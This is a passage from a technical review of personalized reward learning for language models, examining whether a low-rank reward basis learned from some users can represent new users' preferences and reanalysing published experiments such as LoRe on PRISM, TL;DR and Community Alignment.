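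## When a new user's preferences lie within the span

However a developer applies the user weights, they help a new user only if that user's reward function lies in or near the span of the functions learned from other people's choices. Whether it does depends on the people, the training data and the backbone.

### Four premises

The argument for serving new users from a small shared basis has four premises:

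1. People's rewards differ along only a few directions.
2. The seen users' choices reveal those directions.
3. The backbone's embedding encodes them.
4. New users differ along the same directions as the seen users.

A few directions are enough if a few tastes account for most disagreement. If each direction accounts for half as much of the variation between users as the one before it, eight directions cover 99.6% of the variation. If 100 directions contribute equally, eight cover only 8%. People could well have many small, unrelated tastes that no small basis would describe. If instead people hardly differ in any stable respect, a small basis describes everyone, but individual weights add nothing. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from individual weights on PRISM or Community Alignment, which fits this last possibility, although their results do not rule out weaker preferences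 or ones that the embedding encodes differently.

The seen users' comparisons can reveal the direction for a preference only if enough of those users have the preference and have judged responses that differ in it. Suppose 1% of people care strongly about whether an answer cites its sources. About six of the 643 seen PRISM users in Bose and colleagues' experiment would then have this preference. With roughly four comparisons each, they would supply about 25, far too few to determine a direction in 4,096 dimensions.

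The backbone can encode a taste only if it gives different embeddings to responses that the user would judge differently. No backbone can do this for tastes that depend on information missing from its input. For example, a user may dislike hearing the same advice twice, but if the prompt omits last week's conversation, an answer has the same embedding whether or not the user has already heard it. The backbone may also fail to encode other tastes because it discards details that matter to few people.

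Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the embeddings of PRISM's responses, and accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM's small amount of data per person is therefore enough to recover a strong preference that the embedding contains. The result does not show that the embedding contains people's real tastes, because this preference was artificial.

The fourth premise fails if, for example, annotators in five countries supply the training data and the product then launches in a sixth, where people care about forms of address that the annotators never considered. It also fails if people start to care about something new after the developer has fixed the basis. Barreto and colleagues assume in their error bound that raters and future users come from the same population. But new users can combine the raters' tastes in different proportions and still lie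 in the span.

### Three ways to fall outside

If the model cannot describe a user, the user's preferences may lie outside the hull, outside the span, or beyond what the embedding can express. The table gives an example of each for a basis of brevity and warmth.

| Where the user's reward lies | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the hull but inside the span | Likes long answers | Allow negative weights, or add the opposite function |
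| Outside the span but linear in the embedding | Wants cited sources, which one direction of the embedding records | Add a basis function |
| Not linear in the embedding | Dislikes repeated advice | Change the features or what the backbone receives |

More answers from the user don't solve any of these problems, because they only bring the fitted weights closer to the best permitted ones.

When the reward is outside the hull but inside the span, signed weights on the existing basis functions can represent it without new training data. Eldagla and colleagues showed this with 60 simulated users. For 37% of the distinct response pairs, at least two users disagreed about which response was better. With a single basis function, LoRe's non-negative weights predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, about the same as guessing, while signed weights predicted 89.0%. With two basis functions, LoRe predicted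 88.8% because it could learn one function for each side of the disagreement.

If a new user's reward lies outside the span, the developer must add a column to V, which requires evidence about a direction the old basis lacks. The user's own comparisons provide some, but the column has as many unknowns as the embedding has coordinates. The developer therefore usually needs more people with the same taste, or a strong assumption about the missing direction.

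If the reward is not linear in the embedding but the embedding contains the relevant information, a small neural network on top of the embedding may be able to extract it. If the information is missing, no function of the embedding can recover it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) make this point about robots in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. The features the designer chooses limit which rewards the robot can learn, whether it combines those features with a weighted sum or a neural network.

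Their remedy is to have the person teach the missing feature directly. For example, someone who wants a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop starts with the arm above the laptop and guides it away. The person only has to make the feature decrease along the path, so a recording of 20 positions yields 190 ordered pairs. The robot trains a small network on these pairs, adds its output to the list of features, and then learns how much weight the person puts on it. In a simulated environment, non-experts taught useful features this way. Text has no equivalent of guiding an arm, but a user could rank several answers by the quality they care about.

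### How much a partial miss costs

Most users outside the span will be only partly outside it. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be perpendicular directions of equal length that reward brevity, warmth and cited sources. The basis contains only e₁ and e₂, and a new user's reward direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). This user likes brief answers, is indifferent to warmth, and cares most about sources. The closest reward in the span is (0.6, 0, 0), which ranks responses exactly as e₁ does.

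If the user always picks the response with the higher reward and the differences Δ between responses are equally likely to point in any direction, the agreement is 1 − θ/180, as in the earlier example with two directions. Here θ is the angle in degrees between the user's direction and e₁, and only the part of Δ in the plane containing both directions affects which response scores higher along each. The two rankings differ when that part falls into one of two wedges, each θ degrees wide, out of the full 360 degrees.

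The cosine of the angle θ is 0.6, so θ is about 53 degrees and the agreement is about 70%. Adding warmth to the mixture only makes the prediction worse. For example, equal weights on e₁ and e₂ give an angle of 65 degrees and 64% agreement.

The same formula shows that agreement depends heavily on whether people differ along only a few directions. If 100 perpendicular directions contribute equally to a user's reward and the basis contains eight of them, the best angle is 74 degrees and the agreement is 59%. If each direction instead contributes half as much to the reward's squared length as the previous one, a basis containing the eight largest gives 98% agreement.

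Real response differences vary more in some directions than in others. If their components along the three directions are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation s₁ along e₁ and s₃ along e₃, the formula still holds, but with an effective angle whose tangent is 0.8s₃/(0.6s₁).

| How the responses in a pair differ | Effective angle | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Only along e₁ | 0° | 100% |
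| Three times as much along e₁ as along e₃ | 24° | 87% |
| Equally along both | 53° | 70% |
| Three times as much along e₃ as along e₁ | 76° | 58% |
| Only along e₃ | none, since e₁ scores every pair as a tie | 50% |

The user is the same in every row, so held-out accuracy depends on the pairs as well as the user. If the developer tests the model on answers that rarely cite sources, this user looks well served. When a later model starts citing sources in some answers, accuracy drops even though the user's taste has not changed.

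Correlations between qualities also matter. Suppose s₁ and s₃ are equal, but briefer answers tend to cite fewer sources. If the correlation is −0.75, the appeal of brevity and the drawback of fewer sources cancel out for this user, and e₁ predicts their choices no better than chance. If it is −0.9, fitting signed weights would give the user a negative weight on brevity, even though they like brief answers. That weight would predict their choices somewhat better than chance because long answers usually have the sources they want.

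When a user chooses inconsistently, it is harder to detect that a model captures only part of their preferences. If the user picks the less preferred response 20% of the time at random, a perfect model is right 80% of the time and e₁ is right 62% of the time. But a perfect model of another user would also be right 62% of the time if that user randomly picked the less preferred response 38% of the time. The developer can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two users needs a better basis.

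A partial miss also makes steering less effective. Suppose the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with equal variance in all three directions. For the same divergence from the reference policy, optimizing e₁ then raises the user's true reward only 60% as much as optimizing that reward directly would, because the gain is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two reward directions. The steered answers get shorter but don't cite more sources.

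### When users jointly reveal the basis

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns the premise that users reveal the shared directions into a mathematical condition. There is a fixed, finite set of users, and user u's reward is φ(x, y)ᵀw_u. The K shared features φ can be linear in the embedding or come from a neural network. In each round, a random user compares responses, and the developer then refits the features and every user's weights to all the choices so far. The fitted rewards determine the next round's policy, and the developer makes no special effort to explore.

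Kang measures success by regret, which is the reward the user would lose in each round by receiving the response the fitted model ranks highest instead of the one the user would like best. The condition for low regret is that the users together span the reward directions in which an error could change someone's best response.

To state this in symbols, let g(x, y) be the difference between an alternative model's features and the true ones, after subtracting from each feature its average over the reference policy's responses to the prompt. If the weights stay the same, the average squared change in users' rewards is

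$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_u^\top g)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\,g\big],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^\top\big]$$

If this quantity is zero, the alternative features predict every choice as well as the true ones do, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Kang requires

$$\liminf_{r\to0}\;\inf_{A_r}\;\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\,g\big]>0$$

The set A_r contains every alternative model whose weights for each user are within r of the true ones, but which recommends wrong responses so often that users lose at least a fixed amount of reward on average. The infimum is also taken over every model that the developer thinks could be true. A simpler sufficient condition is that G has full rank, so that every error g in the features changes at least one user's reward.

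For example, suppose the features are brevity and warmth. G has full rank if some users have the weights (1, 0) and others (0, 1), but not if every user's weights are a multiple of (1, 1). In the second case, an error that raises a response's brevity score by 1 and lowers its warmth score by 1 leaves every user's reward unchanged.

Kang further assumes that the possible models form a compact set and change continuously with their parameters, and that every user's best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. If the diversity condition also holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring the expected regret down to ε grows only as log(1/ε). Kang proves that if the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has a worst-case total regret of at least a constant times log T after T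 rounds.

However, two other results in the same paper together imply that the condition always holds under these assumptions. One shows that any model that lowers users' reward by a given amount must also predict their choices worse by at least some fixed amount. The other shows that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition. As the (1, 1) example illustrates, an error that cannot be detected from any user's choices changes no user's reward, so it cannot change anyone's best response either. The logarithmic lower bound therefore never applies, and the paper does not establish that diversity is necessary for the users who supplied the data.

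The margin assumption is also hard to satisfy for a language model, since two answers that differ by one word may be almost equally good. Kang defends the assumption by arguing that people cannot reliably perceive very small differences in quality, so it makes sense to ignore them.

The main simulation had ten users and ten features. Each user had 100 prompts, with 100 possible responses per prompt. G had full rank. Kang ran the simulation once at each of three settings of η, which plays the role of 1/β.

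| η | Total regret after 200,000 rounds | Total regret after 400,000 rounds | Last round with any regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Regret almost stopped growing, as the theory predicts. But even in the fastest case, the last mistake came after about 10,000 comparisons per user, far more than a chatbot user will provide. In a second simulation, with fixed datasets and 10, 50 or 100 users, average regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of comparisons. Kang did not simulate a population that lacked diversity, so the experiments do not show what diversity contributes.

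No user joined later. The theorems assume that every user's reward lies in the shared features and that every user takes part in the learning. They address when a developer can learn a basis from a group of people, but do not establish whether a newcomer's reward fits that basis.

### From seen users to a new one

Diversity among the seen users matters more when a new user arrives. In the example where all seen users' weights are multiples of (1, 1), their choices determine only the sum of the brevity and warmth scores. A new user who values only brevity needs the separate brevity score, which may be badly wrong even if the model works perfectly for every seen user.

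Researchers in multi-task learning, where a model learns several related tasks with shared features, have studied this problem as task diversity. For a reward basis, each user is a task. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) explains that a useful guarantee for a new task is possible only if the training tasks are informative about it.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, prove such a guarantee for a method that learns the shared features from the training tasks, freezes them, and fits only the remaining parameters to the new task. For N seen users with n comparisons each and a new user with m comparisons, the new user's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

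$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C_V+N\,C_w}{nN}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_w}{m}}$$

C_V and C_w measure the complexity of the shared features and of one user's weights, respectively. For a linear basis, they are roughly the numbers of parameters, dK and K. The diversity ν measures how well the seen users cover the feature space. If ν is halved, the seen users must supply four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

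Suppose 99 seen users care only about brevity and one cares only about warmth, and the learned warmth score contains an error that no change of weights can correct. The average squared error in the seen users' rewards is then a hundredth of the squared error for a newcomer who cares only about warmth. Measured by this ratio, ν is 0.01, whereas it would be 0.5 if the seen users were split evenly between the two tastes. According to the bound, the uneven group would have to supply 2,500 times as many comparisons as the evenly split group to give newcomers the same guarantee, although fewer may be enough.

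For linear models with squared errors, task diversity depends on how evenly the tasks' weight vectors cover the space. Tripuraneni and colleagues attribute such results to Du and colleagues and to their own earlier work, and extend the idea to other losses and nonlinear features. Kang describes the full-rank condition on G as the counterpart of task diversity for personalized language models.

In this bound, unlike Barreto and colleagues', the error from the shared features keeps shrinking as the same seen users supply more comparisons. Barreto and colleagues draw raters at random from a population, so a small group may miss some of the population's tastes. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead assume that the seen users cover the feature space and that the newcomer's reward is also a function of the true shared features. They therefore assume that an accurately learned basis can describe the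 newcomer.

Some definitions of diversity also allow for a newcomer who does not fit. In *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (2025), which concerns a different type of generative model, the requirement is that for every possible set of shared features,

$$\text{new task's lowest loss}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\nu}\,\big(\text{training tasks' average lowest loss}\big)+\Delta$$

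Each lowest loss is the loss that remains after fitting the task's own parameters as well as possible. Here Δ is a number, not a difference between embeddings. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (2021) calls a similar term the bias introduced by transfer.

When we apply this to rewards and measure each loss as the excess over a perfect model's loss, this term accounts for the user with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If every seen user's reward lies in the plane of brevity and warmth, a basis of e₁ and e₂ can fit them all perfectly. The first term on the right is then zero, but the new user's excess loss is not, so Δ must be at least as large as that excess loss. More comparisons from the same seen users would not reduce it.

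A developer can estimate G from the seen users' fitted weights, but can't use it to tell whether the basis captures this user's preferences. G is a K-by-K matrix, so full rank shows only that the seen users' weights vary along all K functions in the basis. If the basis can't represent a taste for cited sources, G has no row or column for it. The smallest eigenvalue of G also needs careful interpretation, because switching to an equivalent basis can change it without changing any prediction.

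## What tests on unseen users show

To check whether a basis works for new users, a developer has to test it on people whose choices weren't used to learn it. In a typical test, researchers learn the basis from one group, fit weights to a few answers from each member of a second group, and predict the second group's other choices. A high score alone means little, because people share many preferences and a single reward function for everyone already predicts new users' choices fairly well. The more useful measure is how much individual weights improve on that single function's predictions.

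### LoRe's published results

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single reward model on three collections, repeating each experiment with 20 random splits. All the methods used the same embeddings from a pretrained reward model. The table shows the percentage of unseen users' choices that each method predicted.

| Collection | Pretrained reward model | Single reward fitted to seen users | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
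|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 76.1 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 77.8 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 93.6 |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse | 83.7 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| TL;DR, 100 examples per seen user | 57.3 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| TL;DR, 150 examples per seen user | 57.3 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | 57.3 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

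For the most diverse PersonalLLM users, LoRe made about half as many errors as the single reward. But these users are simulated mixtures of ten reward models, so they all lie in the span of ten functions. In the most diverse setting, nearly every user matches just one of the ten models. Each unseen user therefore has about 100 near-duplicates among the 1,000 seen users, which guarantees the diversity that Kang's condition requires. The simulated users also never choose at random, and each comparison pairs a user's favorite of eight responses with their least favorite. The experiment shows that LoRe can find a low-rank structure when there is one, but it doesn't test whether real people's preferences have such a structure.

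The TL;DR users are real people, and LoRe's advantage over the single reward is smaller for them. When the number of examples per seen user rose from 100 to 150, the single reward improved by 4.3 points and LoRe by 0.5, so the gap shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4. Part of the 6.2-point gap therefore arose because the single reward had too little training data. Each user had about 2,000 training pairs, so a test with more examples could have shown whether the gap closes altogether. In Cai and colleagues' later test with 150 examples per seen user, a single reward model reached 68.2%, more than LoRe's published 66.7%.

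The PRISM result is the most striking because LoRe gained 10 points over the single reward with fewer than four examples per person, but in Barreto and colleagues' simulation, weights fitted to five or fewer answers did worse than a single reward. On PRISM, the single reward, VPL and PAL were 3 to 12 points less accurate at predicting the choices of unseen users than those of seen users, while LoRe scored 71.0% for both.

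### The fault in the PRISM data

Later work casts doubt on the PRISM result. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code mistakenly rendered only the rejected responses as lists. With this mistake, LoRe predicted about 98% of held-out choices. After they formatted both responses the same way and discarded 151 conversation turns that had no rejected response, accuracy fell to about 59%, the same as for the pretrained reward model.

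Eldagla and colleagues attribute LoRe's higher published accuracies to this fault, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, which readers cannot check. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, also report that the released code does not reproduce the PRISM results. They blame the preparation of the dataset and link to a public discussion of the problem in the code's repository. Neither paper cites corrected figures from Bose and colleagues.

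The fault does not fully explain the published figures. If it had affected all the data, LoRe should have scored close to 98% on PRISM, and so should a single reward function, which could also have used the formatting to tell the responses apart. The published accuracies were 71.0% for LoRe and 61.0% for the single reward function. The original experiments may have used a different version of the code, or the fault may have affected only some of the data.

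PRISM is the only collection that Eldagla and colleagues have in common with Bose and colleagues, and it is the one Rezk and colleagues name. There is no evidence that the fault affected the PersonalLLM or TL;DR results. On PRISM, though, nobody else's run of LoRe has come close to 71.0% for unseen users. Cai and colleagues obtained 63.1%, and Rezk and colleagues obtained 56.5% and 60.3% with two versions of the training procedure.

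### Separating shared from individual preferences

A personalized model can beat a single reward simply because it learned the shared preferences better. With Reward Basis Decomposition, researchers can check this by setting every user's individual term δ_u to zero after training, leaving only the population direction. Any drop in accuracy is the individual terms' contribution.

Eldagla and colleagues tested the model on 200 English-language users of Community Alignment, with five ranks and five random seeds. The full model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. Removing the individual terms made almost no difference. Their average contribution was −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the whole gain came from the population direction.

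A strong penalty on δ_u could have produced this result by making the model treat all users alike. The researchers therefore tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and found no benefit from the individual terms at any of them. They also found none when they looked separately at the 141 users with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.

Another test scored users' choices with a reward direction fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. If individual directions captured taste, a user's own direction should do better. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was approximately zero.

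With a single basis function, individual weights can change a predicted choice only by making the user's total weight negative, which reverses every prediction. This happened in 13 of 1,000 fits. If those users had the opposite taste, and the population direction predicted only a third of their choices, reversing it would have raised average accuracy by about 0.4 points. Instead, average accuracy fell by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of the same size. This suggests that the population direction predicted about half of these users' choices correctly, and that they were hard to predict rather than opposed to the majority.

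### Adapting to 60 new users

Eldagla and colleagues learned the basis and the population direction from 140 Community Alignment users, froze both, and then fitted a new δ_u for each of 60 unseen users. The table gives average accuracy over three random seeds, with standard deviations for the differences.

| Answers from each new user | Population direction | With individual weights | Difference, in points |
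|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Individual weights never improved the predictions, even with 50 answers. But the population direction beat the pretrained reward model by 2.9 points on unseen users, about the same margin as on the users who supplied its training data.

How a developer fits a single reward can affect accuracy more than personalization does. Eldagla and colleagues also used logistic regression to fit a single direction, which predicted 57.6% of held-out choices on PRISM and 64.9% on Community Alignment. The population direction, taken from a separate fit of their own model, predicted 63.3% and 70.5%. Both are single linear reward functions on the same embeddings, but their accuracies differ by more than 5 points on each dataset, about twice LoRe's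 advantage on TL;DR with 150 examples. A carefully fitted personalized model can therefore outperform a poorly fitted single reward even if everyone has the same taste.

### Could the method have found individual tastes?

A method may find no individual preferences because it cannot detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on data they knew contained such preferences.

One test used the 60 simulated users from the comparison of signed and non-negative weights. Each user liked a few of ten concepts and disliked a few others. All users judged the same pool of responses. If each user had received responses written to suit them, a single reward could have learned to recognize such responses without knowing who was choosing. The researchers also held out whole prompts, so the model could not memorize which response had won. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52%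 of choices, and the users' own fitted directions predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction predicted their choices 40 points better than another user's direction did.

Signed weights did clearly better for these users when the basis had a single function. On real data, individual weights did not help even when they could be negative, so nothing so far suggests that restricting them to non-negative values is the reason they don't help.

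The method predicted accurately without recovering each user's taste exactly. In a related test, only about half of the users had a fitted direction that was closer to their own true direction than to anyone else's.

The second control was a preference that the researchers planted in PRISM's embeddings. They divided users into two groups and chose a direction r. They then replaced the existing differences between chosen and rejected responses along r with an artificial difference that had opposite signs for the two groups. With 15 pairs per user, a separate direction for each user predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for one direction for all users.

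The planted preference was very strong, however. Even at its weakest, it was half the median length of a difference vector. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical difference vector has a component of only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction, so the weakest planted preference was about 32 times as large as the usual variation along such a direction. The test therefore doesn't show how weak a preference the method can detect.

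### Different vectors, same predictions

Eldagla and colleagues also split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. If responses differed equally in all directions, the two halves' rewards would agree on 62% of comparisons.

The two directions made nearly the same predictions. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's held-out choices, and the second half's own direction predicted 67.2%. The two directions' scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, which corresponds to agreement on about 87% of comparisons if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The directions apparently differ mostly along coordinates in which real responses hardly vary, so the choices give little information about those coordinates.

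A large angle between two users' reward directions is therefore poor evidence that the users disagree, because the data may have left much of each vector undetermined. Researchers have to compare predictions on actual responses to find out whether the users want different things.

Unseen users from a different population are a harder test. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained reward model and 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.03, but their scores had a correlation of 0.61.

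### From predicted choices to written answers

All the accuracies so far are for finished responses. Rezk and colleagues asked whether a reward that predicts a new user's choices also makes a language model write what that user wants. They used reward-guided decoding, which chooses each token by adding a multiple of the reward to the token's log-probability. They then measured policy accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the response the user chose has the higher combined score.

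They tested several methods on 31 unseen TL;DR users and 139 unseen PRISM users. On PRISM, they used the participants' real choices, whereas *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* had tested PReF on simulated ones.

| Reward | TL;DR, reward accuracy | TL;DR, policy accuracy (1.7-billion-parameter model) | PRISM, reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward for everyone | 73.7% | 60.3% | 64.5% |
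| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% | 56.5% |
| PReF, adapted for decoding | 65.3% | 49.7% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 87.0% | not tested | 62.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% | 60.3% |

On TL;DR, LoRe clearly beat the single reward on both measures. It was the only method in the table to beat the language model without any reward, which had a policy accuracy of 64.6%. But these TL;DR data may differ from those in the other studies. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences as "binary stylistic preferences", and accuracies above 80% are surprisingly high when other researchers reached at most 70% on the labelers' choices. Perhaps the data resemble the version Chen and colleagues used, in which each user consistently prefers either longer or shorter summaries. If so, LoRe's success would show again that a small basis works well when users fall into a few clear types.

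On PRISM, no personalized method matched the single reward. The reward models had a backbone of only half a billion parameters and, unlike in the original work, LoRe did not start from a pretrained reward model, so a larger backbone might give different results. But every method compared, including the single reward, had the same restriction.

Across methods, reward accuracy and policy accuracy were only weakly related. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if both measures ordered the methods identically, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. The PRISM figures are especially uncertain because measuring policy accuracy took so much computation that the test used only one comparison per user. With 139 comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

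Policy accuracy still measures how a model scores existing text, so Rezk and colleagues built a third test, Pref-LaMP, in which the model writes titles for researchers' abstracts. They use the researcher's actual title as the preferred response and the title of a similar paper as the rejected one. They can then compare the model's title with the actual one by counting shared words.

For 126 unseen researchers, the single reward picked the right title 85.0% of the time and LoRe 65.6%. Despite this gap of almost 20 points, a 7-billion-parameter model produced titles that matched the real ones equally well whichever reward guided it, with word-overlap scores of 45.96 for the single reward and 45.97 for LoRe. Without any reward, the score was 45.46. The single reward still scored its own guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, so a developer who used the same reward for guidance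 and evaluation would have reported a near-perfect result.

Adding eight of the researcher's earlier preferences to the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract, scored 48.90, higher than any reward. Rezk and colleagues recommend this approach for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

Pref-LaMP is a limited test of personal taste because anyone can usually tell which of two titles belongs to an abstract without knowing the researcher. A single reward should therefore do well, leaving little for individual weights to add. The examples in the prompt may also have helped by showing what academic titles in the field look like. The study has no comparison using another researcher's examples, so it can't show how much of the gain was personal. The test does show that developers should not treat a reward's accuracy on unseen users as evidence that it will improve the answers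 those users receive.

### New users with unseen goals

In most tests, unseen users are new people with kinds of taste already seen in training. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, instead left one type of user out of training and then used 30 answers to adapt to that type. They worked with simulated control tasks rather than language. In one task, a robot arm can reach for any of four goals, and each user cares about only one of them. In the other, users want a car to drive fast, keep to the right lane or avoid collisions.

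Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L) applies the PCA procedure of Luo and colleagues to vectors that an encoder computes from recorded movements. It keeps both ends of every direction PCA finds. A new user's weight on each direction depends on how well that direction alone predicts the user's answers. The encoder has two versions, only one of which uses the identities of the people who made the training choices.

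The table shows results for the omitted user types. The return is the true reward the user receives when a policy trained on the fitted reward controls the arm or the car.

| Task and measure | P3L with identities | P3L without identities | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, choices predicted | 100% | 94.3% | 42.3% |
| Robot arm, return | 32.6 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Car, choices predicted | 81.3% | 78.0% | 42.7% |
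| Car, return | 4.9 | 7.1 | −5.3 |

Both versions of P3L predicted most choices of users whose goals no seen user had shared, but this doesn't show that the method can represent tastes outside its span. For the robot arm, P3L used only two principal components. Some of the goals conflict directly, such as reaching left and reaching right, so reversing a direction that suits one user can produce another user's reward. The omitted user's reward was therefore probably outside the convex hull of the seen users' rewards but in or near their span.

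PCA can also find a direction for the omitted goal if the training data contain movements towards it, even though nobody in the training group prefers that goal. Joint learning fits the basis to the group's preferences, so that basis is unlikely to include such a direction. In language, a PCA basis could similarly cover a taste that no training user has if the training responses vary in the relevant quality.

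The tests were also small, with only 15 choices each for the arm and 10 for the car, and the simulated users have much simpler tastes than chatbot users. The comparison for new users includes VPL, which did worse than chance, but not a single reward shared by all users. P3L therefore adapts better than VPL in these tests, but they don't show how much fitting weights to each user improves on using the same reward for everyone.

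Here too, how well a method predicted a user's choices did not reliably indicate how well its policy performed. For the user who wanted the car to drive fast, VPL predicted every test choice incorrectly, but its policy earned a return of 5.6, slightly more than either version of P3L. For one omitted goal of the robot arm, both versions of P3L predicted every test choice correctly, yet their returns were 35.0 and 15.1. A reward can rank a handful of recorded movements correctly and still be a poor guide to the new movements that a policy tries during training.

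### Why individual weights add so little

Apart from LoRe's published PRISM result, the gains for unseen chatbot users are small or absent. On PRISM, the best personalized method beat a single reward by 1.4 points in Lee and colleagues' experiments and by 0.7 points in Cai and colleagues' experiments with the same embeddings. In Rezk and colleagues' experiments, it scored 1.8 points lower than the single reward. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found no gain. These results have several possible explanations, which have different consequences for a developer.

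People may differ little in any stable way. Which answer a person prefers may depend mostly on the question, their mood and chance, which fixed user weights cannot capture. This explanation fits both the lack of any difference between a user's own direction and a stranger's and the nearly identical predictions from the two halves of the population. But the survey by Zhang and colleagues found that substantial numbers of people lean towards opposite values, so some individual differences probably exist.

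Small differences between reward functions would also be hard to see in these tests. Two similar reward functions disagree mainly about pairs that the user finds almost equally good, and the user's choices within such pairs are close to random. If a user's own reward function predicts 67% of their choices, one whose scores have a correlation of 0.94 with it (an effective angle of 20 degrees) would still predict about 66%. Errors in estimating the user's individual weights from noisy answers can easily lower accuracy by more than the one percentage point that those weights could add.

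Averages can also hide rare tastes. If 5% of Community Alignment users had gained 10 points from individual weights and nobody else had been affected, the average would have risen by 0.5 points, and the researchers would probably have noticed. If only 1% had gained that much, the rise would have been 0.1 points, which is within the noise. The results are therefore evidence against strong tastes being common, but they provide little evidence about whether the shared reward serves a small minority badly.

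Having too few answers per person may plausibly explain the PRISM result, since most people there supplied only a few informative comparisons. That explanation is less plausible for Community Alignment, where even users with 250 pairs did not benefit, but having too few people could still explain the result. A taste shared by 1% of users would appear in only one or two of the 140 people from whom the researchers learned the basis for newcomers, so the basis would probably lack it.

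The backbone may also have discarded information that distinguishes one person's preferences from another's. Eldagla and colleagues used embeddings from one frozen reward model, which its developers had trained to recognize generally good answers. The planted preferences cannot test this explanation, because the researchers inserted them directly into the embeddings. The best evidence comes from studies that trained the backbone along with the basis, and it is mixed. Lee and colleagues obtained their small gain on PRISM only with their adjusted loss, and Rezk and colleagues found no gain. Both studies used small models. Running the same test with several larger backbones, both frozen and trained, would be more informative.

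Finally, the prompts and responses may not have given people much chance to disagree. This is a serious concern for PRISM, whose answers were sampled independently and were often similar. The explanation is weaker for Community Alignment, whose answers were designed to differ in values. But Eldagla and colleagues included only English-language users, which left out much of the variation between countries. They also averaged accuracy over all pairs. If a person's values affect one choice in twenty, individual weights that improve those predictions by 10 percentage points raise overall accuracy by only half a point, even though those may be the choices the person cares about most.

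The Community Alignment results make it unlikely that most users have strong, stable tastes that this backbone encodes and that 50 answers would reveal. For users without such tastes, a well-fitted population direction is the safer choice. The results do not show whether these users' tastes are weak, rare or confined to a few topics, or are missing from the embedding. More answers per user could help with weak tastes, but rare tastes require data from more people, and tastes missing from the embedding require a different backbone.

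## Detecting a user outside the span

A reward basis may predict a new user's choices badly because no weights can express the user's taste. But the user may also choose inconsistently, have answered too few questions, or have a reward that is inside the span but outside the convex hull to which the method restricts rewards. The developer needs to know the cause, because collecting more answers solves only one of these problems. The developer can't tell from the fitted weights, since every fitting method returns weights for every user.

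As of October 2026, no published test seems to exist for whether a language-model user lies outside the span of a reward basis. The closest method is from Cai and colleagues, who identify hard-to-learn users by their training loss, but they use it to reweight users already seen in training, not to test new ones. Psychometrics, recommender systems and robotics have related methods. The score test and the tie questions described below adapt standard statistics to a reward basis. Their sample sizes come from calculations under the Bradley–Terry model, not from experiments with users.

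| Why predictions are poor | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The method confines the weights to the hull | Signed weights predict new choices better |
| Too few answers | Accuracy keeps rising as the user answers more |
| Noisy answers | The user often answers a repeated question differently |
| A direction missing from the basis | Errors follow a direction of the embedding outside the span |
| A taste missing from the embedding | Repeated answers agree, but errors follow no direction of the embedding |

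### Ruling out the hull and a shortage of answers

The easiest explanation to check is that the user lies outside the hull of the reward functions but within their span. The developer can refit the same answers with signed weights and compare the two fits on held-out choices, which requires no new data. If the signed weights predict those choices clearly better, the existing basis can still serve the user.

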